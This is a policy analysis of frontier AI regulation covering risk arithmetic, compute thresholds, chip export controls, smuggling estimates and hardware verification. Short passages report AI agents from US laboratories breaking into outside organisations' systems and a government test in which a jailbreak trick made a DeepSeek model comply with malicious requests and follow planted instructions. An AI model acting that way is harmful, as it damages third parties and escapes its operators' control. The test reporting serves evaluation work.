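In an invented example, a careful developer has a specific risk of 5% and a careless one has a specific risk of 25%. Other figures would produce a similar pattern.

| Common risk | Careful developer trains | Careless developer trains | Benefit of moving the run to the careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| 20% | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
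| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 10 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 2 points |

Yudkowsky and Soares's view belongs near the bottom of the table, where it hardly matters who trains the model and only preventing the training run would help much. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy are near the top, where most of the problem is choosing who trains the model.

The benefit disappears if the method of moving the run raises the common risk enough. If the common risk starts at 20%, a chip ban that cut the specific risk from 25% to 5% would still help as long as the resulting race didn't push the common risk above about 37%. If the common risk starts at 90%, an increase of just over two points would cancel the benefit. People who are most afraid of loss of control therefore have the most reason to worry about starting a race, even if they think some developers are worse than others.

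Delaying the careless developer is also different from stopping it. If the careful developer trains first and the careless one trains a similar model a few years later, the world faces both developers' specific risks. With a common risk of 20% that applies once, the total chance of catastrophe is 43%, compared with 24% if the careless developer never trains. In this calculation, a temporary lead helps only if someone uses the time to lower the common risk, improve the second developer's practices or stop its project.

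A safety rule for every developer could reduce both parts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits that risk, the chance falls to about 40%. If the risk at full speed were only 25%, an equally effective regime would cut it to 10%. These figures are judgments chosen to illustrate a model, but they show why someone might prefer to regulate all developers even if they believe some are safer than others.

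### Evidence about developers

The calculation depends on an estimate of how much developers differ, and there is little evidence to base one on. In 2026, AI agents run by US laboratories broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The laboratories' failure to contain their own agents weakens a common defence of the headquarters test, which is that American developers can be trusted with chips that Chinese developers can't.

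The reported incidents don't show that American laboratories are more dangerous than Chinese ones. Laboratories with the most capable agents will probably have the most serious break-ins, and those that investigate and disclose their failures will look worse than those that don't. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents for a given amount of use, from developers in both countries with the same duty to report, and no such figures exist.

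Tests of the models themselves are easier to compare. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models against leading American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

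Such large differences support the view that a developer's practices affect the risk of misuse. However, the test covered only one Chinese company, and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, so independent replication would be valuable. A developer also can't necessarily control a model just because it refuses criminals' requests. The results are therefore better evidence about misuse by others than about loss of control, which worries Scher and colleagues most.

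The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025. Independent experts graded seven developers on areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and openness. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The American companies xAI and Meta each received a D, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each received an F.

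The experts relied mostly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a developer that works carefully but publishes little would get a poor grade. This probably lowers the grades of the Chinese companies, which face government rules at home and less pressure to publish voluntary safety policies. The grades are also more than a year old, and they measure policies more than results.

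Even if the grades are accurate, they don't closely follow nationality. The American companies scored better on average, but xAI and Meta were closer to the Chinese developers than to Anthropic. The headquarters test doesn't capture this difference because it treats all five American companies alike.

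## Does training compute still identify the dangerous activity?

An activity-based rule applies to every developer, so nobody has to decide which ones to trust. But it needs a measurable activity that indicates danger. EU and state laws use the total FLOP used to train a model, as do most proposed caps. Since governments chose this measure, developers have learned to get better models from the same training compute, and sometimes from less.

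### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler defend the use of training compute largely on practical grounds. With a given training method, more compute predictably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold therefore gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. If the law relied on test scores instead, a developer could make the model do badly on the test without making it less capable.

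Developers can also estimate training compute before a run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, but they can't test a model before it exists. The company that supplies the chips can check how much compute a customer has used without reading its code, so training compute is hard to hide from that company. Runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, so a high threshold spares most small firms.

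They call compute a crude proxy for risk because compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, each only loosely. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and the harm a model can do depends partly on who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. The proxy is weakest for specialised models. Biological design tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and it isn't clear that their abilities depend on compute in the same way.

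For general models, the link between compute and capability has held up fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They describe the relationship as:

C = k × ln(F) + b

From three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimate that training with ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability score if training methods stay the same. That is more than a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

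### If efficiency improves threefold a year

Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but their data are consistent with anything from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. A threefold gain a year is a reasonable working figure, and Scher and colleagues used it for their draft treaty.

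At that rate, the compute that matches 10^26 FLOP today will be, in three years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The chip numbers assume 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute in three years that matches 10^26 FLOP today | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Compute needed today to match 10^26 FLOP in three years |
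|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,500 | 10^26 |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,100 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

A fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore become much weaker. If training efficiency tripled every year, in three years the cap would allow a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train today, more than any of the four proposed caps permits. To keep capability constant, the authority would have to divide the cap by three every year. After three years, Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could reach in about a month on their assumptions. This is why they also want to restrict research into better training methods.

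A fixed trigger can miss future models that are as capable as the ones it covers today. In three years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the state and EU thresholds. The trigger would still cover the newest frontier models if their training runs kept growing. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

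Whether the trigger has failed depends on what the regulator wants to watch. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a certain level of risk. Over three years, a threshold that tracked the cutting edge at fivefold annual growth would rise from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, while one that tracked today's level of capability would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. These differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a regulator that wants to watch both groups needs two thresholds.

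Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in lowering a threshold as methods improve, because a lower threshold would cover more start-ups and university researchers. They also point out that a given level of capability may become less dangerous as society adapts. A regulator could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for better methods, but Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now. Measuring it requires testing the finished model, and outsiders might need access to the developer's secrets to check the result.

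Yearly averages can also be misleading. An earlier estimate put the gain in efficiency at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gain could be only twentyfold in very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP. If efficiency improves more slowly at small scales, a low cap might last longer than the table suggests, though 10^16 FLOP is only a hundred-millionth of the lowest proposed cap. The paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another change of that size could make a cap obsolete between two annual reviews.

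### Better models from smaller runs

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

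This probably explains how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at a high reasoning setting. Without better methods, a gain of 0.56 would require about 28 times the compute (e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of growth.

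A reduction in compute of this size can change a model's legal status. *How to update if pre training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, implies that GPT-4.5's pretraining took 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP. If this rough outside estimate is right, a developer that needed a tenth as much compute could build an equally capable model with 3–6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state threshold but above the EU's.

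Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because the new reasoning methods were hard to apply at GPT-4.5's scale and competitors left it little time. Developers could also increase post-training compute very quickly while it was a small share of the total, but they couldn't do so for much more than a year, because post-training would soon use about as much compute as pretraining. On this view, reasoning methods gave developers a large one-time saving in compute, after which better models would again need bigger training runs. But any developer that wants to stay below a threshold can still use that saving.

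Reasoning models also do better with more time to work on a question, which takes more compute after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Training compute is the same whether the owner gives a model ten seconds or ten hours to find a flaw in a bank's software. Only a limit on running speed, like Aguirre's, or on access to chips would address that difference.

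Tadepalli considers a more extreme case, asking whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers if AI systems did a growing share of AI research. It does in 49% of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. The compute in his model runs AI researchers that have already been trained, so a cap on training compute wouldn't count it. But his model leaves out limits on training and experiments, and a cap might slow the process by restricting those. If he is right about the feedback, the threefold rate in the worked example could increase.

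Distillation from a stronger model hides compute in a different way. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates because the compute used in the final training run can mislead about what such a model can do. A universal cap would restrict the stronger model too, but only if governments adopted it before anyone trained that model. Once the stronger model exists, developers can transfer many of its abilities to other models in much smaller runs.

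Dangerous abilities may therefore spread to models far below any threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that first appear in frontier models are likely to reach, within a year, open models that run on a personal computer. A threshold could still give regulators early warning when an ability first appears, but it would do little about later models with the same ability.

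### What counts as training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is out of date because, by mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10–20% of training compute and expected its share to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

A law that counts more than pretraining has to settle several awkward questions. EU and California law already seem to differ on synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan add these:

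- **Failed runs.** Training often breaks down, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. Should the lost work count? Should an experiment count if it didn't improve the model?
- **Continual learning.** If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Counting all the compute used to run it could push many ordinary models over the threshold.
- **Designs found by AI.** A model above the threshold might discover a much more efficient design. Should a small model that uses the design count as if it had crossed the threshold too?

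Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the strictest accounting standard in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for synthetic data, abandoned versions and any teacher model it trains for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out repeated work and abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues think this would encourage developers to move compute into the exempt categories. They cite DeepSeek's claim that DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of the stronger model that helped train it.

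The choice of standard could easily determine whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, 1 × 10^25 on repeating work after a failure, and 4 × 10^25 on versions it abandons. Heim and Koessler's method gives a total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and Casper and colleagues' gives 1.5 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the model only under the second method.

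Casper and colleagues would allow two main exemptions. Developers wouldn't have to count freely available models and data made by others, or work done only to reduce risks to society. A developer could exploit the first exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as freely available. To prevent this, regulators could count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised report that auditors could check.

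They also want separate thresholds for money and compute. Machine-generated data costs little but uses a lot of compute, while human-written data can be expensive but uses almost no compute. A developer might shift from one to the other to stay under a single threshold, but would find it harder to stay under two. Toner and Fist expect this kind of avoidance if the duties are heavy. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments to avoid being reported.

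Accounting errors would matter more under a cap than under a trigger. A developer that miscounts under a trigger may have to write an extra report. Under a cap, a hardware failure near the end of a training run could make finishing the run illegal if the repeated work counted toward the limit. A regulator that ignored repeated work would avoid this problem but would need a way to verify that reported failures were real.

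### Regulating developers by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. The spending test in Anthropic's proposed federal framework also uses $1 billion, and neither test depends on nationality.

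Under the sample law, a company above the threshold would be covered however it trained its models, even if it replaced pretraining with reinforcement learning or used many small models instead of one large one. Regulators wouldn't need to decide when an update becomes a new model, because the company could report regularly on all the models it was training, storing or running. The test also fits how laboratories use compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI devoted most of its 2024 compute to experiments, which a limit on individual training runs would largely miss.

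The duties could also extend beyond the models. A company might let a spy steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these failures can be dangerous regardless of any single model's properties. They don't endorse particular duties, but suggest a range from public disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive.

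A company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this fairly easily, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and few firms are near the frontier. This is persuasive for well-known companies such as OpenAI, which could hardly pass off its subsidiaries as unrelated start-ups.

Small developers are a much bigger problem. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a firm could train a 10^26 FLOP model every year, spend another $900 million on staff and experiments, and remain below the threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, matching today's 10^26 FLOP model in three years would cost about $2.6 million in chip rental, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they don't have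 a good answer to this. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models.

A secret developer could also escape. Auditors can check a company's published accounts, but a foreign military laboratory can hide its budget, and a private company may lie about its AI spending. Spending is also a poor basis for a cap, because limiting research budgets would restrict salaries and safety work as well as training. The proposal is therefore better suited to supervising known companies than to preventing anyone from building a dangerous model.

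Lawmakers could combine the tests by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year or trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. The combined rule would cover a rich laboratory with very efficient methods and a small firm that rents an enormous cluster. It would still miss a small firm with very efficient methods, which is the hardest case for every test based on quantity.

### Which problems also affect chip controls

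In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that US chip controls, like training thresholds, depend on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of better AI. He is right about efficiency, which weakens a fixed compute limit as it improves. BIS's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP on remote access allows about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days. If efficiency triples each year, in three years that much compute could do what takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

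Distillation weakens chip controls as well. A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to query an American model over the internet and train a smaller model on the answers. Once a developer publishes a model that runs on a personal computer, restrictions on data-centre chips can't stop people from using it.

The growth of reasoning models weakens chip controls less than it weakens training thresholds, because a company needs chips whether it uses them for pretraining, reinforcement learning or answering questions. Under chip controls, officials also don't have to decide whether failed training runs count toward a threshold. But they have to choose the right measure of a chip, since one with modest total processing performance (TPP) but fast memory can still be valuable for reasoning models.

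The importance of efficiency gains depends on the purpose of the control. If American and Chinese methods improve equally fast, the ratio that matters for strategic denial stays the same, but both countries can build models that were previously out of reach. A constant ratio does little for a control meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, or to keep a particular weapon from a rival.

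## What each design needs in order to be enforced

Officials enforcing an actor-based rule must know who owns and uses the chips, sometimes years after the sale, while those enforcing an activity-based rule must know what the chips are computing. Governments have only patchy information about either. Ansari points out that US export controls depend on checking users after a sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. The November 2026 rule adds checks on data-centre customers, though much of the information for these checks comes from the customers themselves. Training thresholds also depend on self-reporting, since neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify developers' compute figures.

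### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the total from known cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

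Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on their speed at 8 bits, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them.

The first estimate starts with alleged shipments totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected cases. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely yearly sales, and adds chips that buyers obtained without a seller.

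| Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged shipments, adjusted for errors and undetected cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sales on the Chinese grey market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk analyst, had a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model, so these studies confirm each other less strongly than they appear to.

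The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the diverted compute, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had found 200,000 H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 2 million. Just two cases, involving Super Micro servers and a company called Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged shipments.

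China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries' trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so this is supporting evidence at best.

Smuggling on this scale seriously weakens the controls but doesn't make them worthless. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same money buys a Chinese company less compute. Licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for China, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling before 2026.

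### Prosecutions and investigations

US prosecutors had charged 14 people in five cases over Nvidia equipment by 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Some defendants have pleaded guilty, and in one case a court excluded key evidence.

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary and that most of them ended up in China, but according to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

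In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a small California technology company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips. The alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, so even if the prosecution succeeds, the chips will have been in use for years.

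Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's "central figure". The case included the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal chip exports.

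C4ADS (2026), a non-profit investigative group, also looked for diversion in public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together, the two totals are less than 1% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS says its totals are almost certainly too low, since it counted only chips that the available records named explicitly.

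Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it is to establish who owns a company and where its chips are. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and that its opaque ownership may have Chinese ties. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere else.

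The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but it didn't add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). A company can buy many chips in that time. A trade expert told The Atlantic that the wording of the listing might still let Megaspeed obtain many kinds of AI chips.

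### The agency's capacity

BIS has a small staff to enforce these controls. Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and that its resources were "spread too thin". Fewer than 200 of the staff are special agents, according to The Atlantic. The unit also enforces controls on many goods besides chips.

The administration wants to raise BIS's total budget from $235 million in 2026 to $450 million in 2027 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request includes 290 more agents and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler's unit would grow to 669 positions, with 65 officials overseas.

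Congress hasn't always approved such requests. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that the administration asked for $303 million for 2026. The agency received about $68 million less. This time, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, most of the requested amount.

Money alone may not be enough for enforcement. The GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that the agency had no long-term staffing plan. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department had assigned some BIS agents to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and said he faced unusually high levels of credible threats.

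BIS completed 1,840 export checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. But the total covers every kind of controlled export, and a server that is in the right building during an inspection can be moved the next day.

### Checking where a chip is

A more continuous check would time each chip's replies to servers in known places, the method Heim described for the Diffusion Rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the chip signs each reply, so no other chip can answer for it. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

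Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the message and reply can have covered at most 1,500 km in total, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer is less informative, since an ordinary network delay might explain it.

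This check needs no inspectors and reveals only a chip's general location. However, each chip must protect the secret key that produces its signature, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's responses. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. Inspectors with access to the data centre could instead count chips and install cameras immediately.

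Location checks would help catch smuggling, but they wouldn't detect prohibited rentals. A chip in Malaysia reports the same location whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI company.

### Verifying a limit on training

To verify a training limit, inspectors must also learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart divide the work into three steps: locating the chips, excluding sites incapable of a large run, and confirming that the remaining sites aren't carrying one out.

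The last step can use **compute accounting**, in which the operator records how its chips spend their time and then demonstrates that too little time is unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s that run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for their draft treaty, one H100 completes about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take:

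10^24 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 280,000 chip-hours

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 4% of the site's time in a month, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of that time to rule one out. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to account for just over 61%. A run of 10^27 FLOP could not fit into the month, although a developer could spread one over several years.

Inspectors must then check that the records are true. They could repeat a sample of the recorded work and compare the results, but doing so might reveal trade secrets or military research. Both governments would need a data centre that they trusted to keep this information secret, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

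Software can also classify work from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters are cheaper and already in place, but they show only roughly how much computing a site does.

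Limits on what chips can do may be easier to verify than records of what they did. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because slow connections can carry text, but it couldn't efficiently join a training run that requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly. Inspectors would need access to the site, but not to anyone's code. The method may be less effective against reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating answers.

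### Hardware that counts or refuses work

The chip could count its own operations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they aren't secure enough to use against someone determined to cheat. A meter used for governance would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. One proposal would place 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

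Another design, the **flexible hardware-enabled guarantee**, or flexHEG, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work or block work that breaks a rule. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Ansari is more cautious about on-chip meters in general. His 2026 review cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, and he finds that the tools a treaty needs most are also the least mature. He argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a state.

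Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. A chip designed to enforce a treaty would raise the same fear of hidden vulnerabilities that Beijing reportedly had about the H200. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving each device two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the processors disagree.

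They would also test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test a fraction p of all devices and a cheat has altered n of them, the chance of testing at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors test one device in a thousand at random, their chance of finding at least one altered device is about 10% when there are 100, 63% when there are 1,000, and more than 99% when there are 5,000. Sampling is therefore likely to catch preparations for a large secret training run but miss a few altered chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that even a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

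The next table summarises the state of the main tools.

| Tool | Readiness | Helps to show who has the chips | Helps to show what they compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use for commercial purposes | Yes | Only how much |
| Inspectors and cameras | Possible now, with access | Yes | Partly |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | No | Roughly how much |
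| Software that classifies work | Works with cooperative operators; untested against cheats | No | Yes |
| Limits on connections between chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | No | Rules out some training |
| Location checks by response time | Needs more secure chips | Location only | No |
| Repeating recorded work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | No | Yes |
| Secure meters and flexHEG | Needs years of development | Partly | Yes |

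### Chips that nobody has declared

None of these tools helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can find large sites fairly reliably from their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail if better training methods force governments to lower their limits. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search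 for hidden sites, partly because several distant sites may be able to train one model together.

### How the demands compare

Chip controls require BIS to watch resellers, data centres and their customers in dozens of countries, any of which might be acting for someone else. A training limit covers more sites the lower it is set. According to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these sites probably do little AI training, but inspectors would have to establish that. Enforcing a training limit might therefore involve fewer parties than the present chip controls if the limit is high, but far more if it is low.

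Training limits are more intrusive to enforce than export controls. An export official asks who owns a customer and where the chips are, and can usually leave the customer's work private. Someone checking a training limit may need to see records of that work, repeat some of it or keep inspectors on site. Limits on connections would reduce the intrusion, as would flexHEG if it works.

The two designs also differ in how much damage one failure does. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment probably held eight H100s each, or 216 in all. Under a policy of strategic denial, the harm from smuggling grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so these would make almost no difference to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. But on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the same chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 54 days and break their proposed ban. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take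 them nearly 150 years, so a cap at that level could remain effective after many failures of this size.

The United States can refuse to sell chips to China without China's consent, but it needs help from countries such as Malaysia to enforce the refusal, because BIS can't easily search a foreign warehouse without the local government's permission. The United States could also verify a limit on its own developers without asking China. It would need China's cooperation to verify a limit on Chinese developers, because satellites can't reveal what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it soon, but only with strong political will and some participation by the inspected countries.

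### What a chip registry could do for both

A chip registry, which records the owner and location of each advanced chip from the factory onwards, would help enforce either design. Belfield's proposed registry would begin with reports from a few firms, which is practical partly because only three companies make the fast memory that advanced chips need. No complete registry exists yet, but some of the necessary information already exists. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

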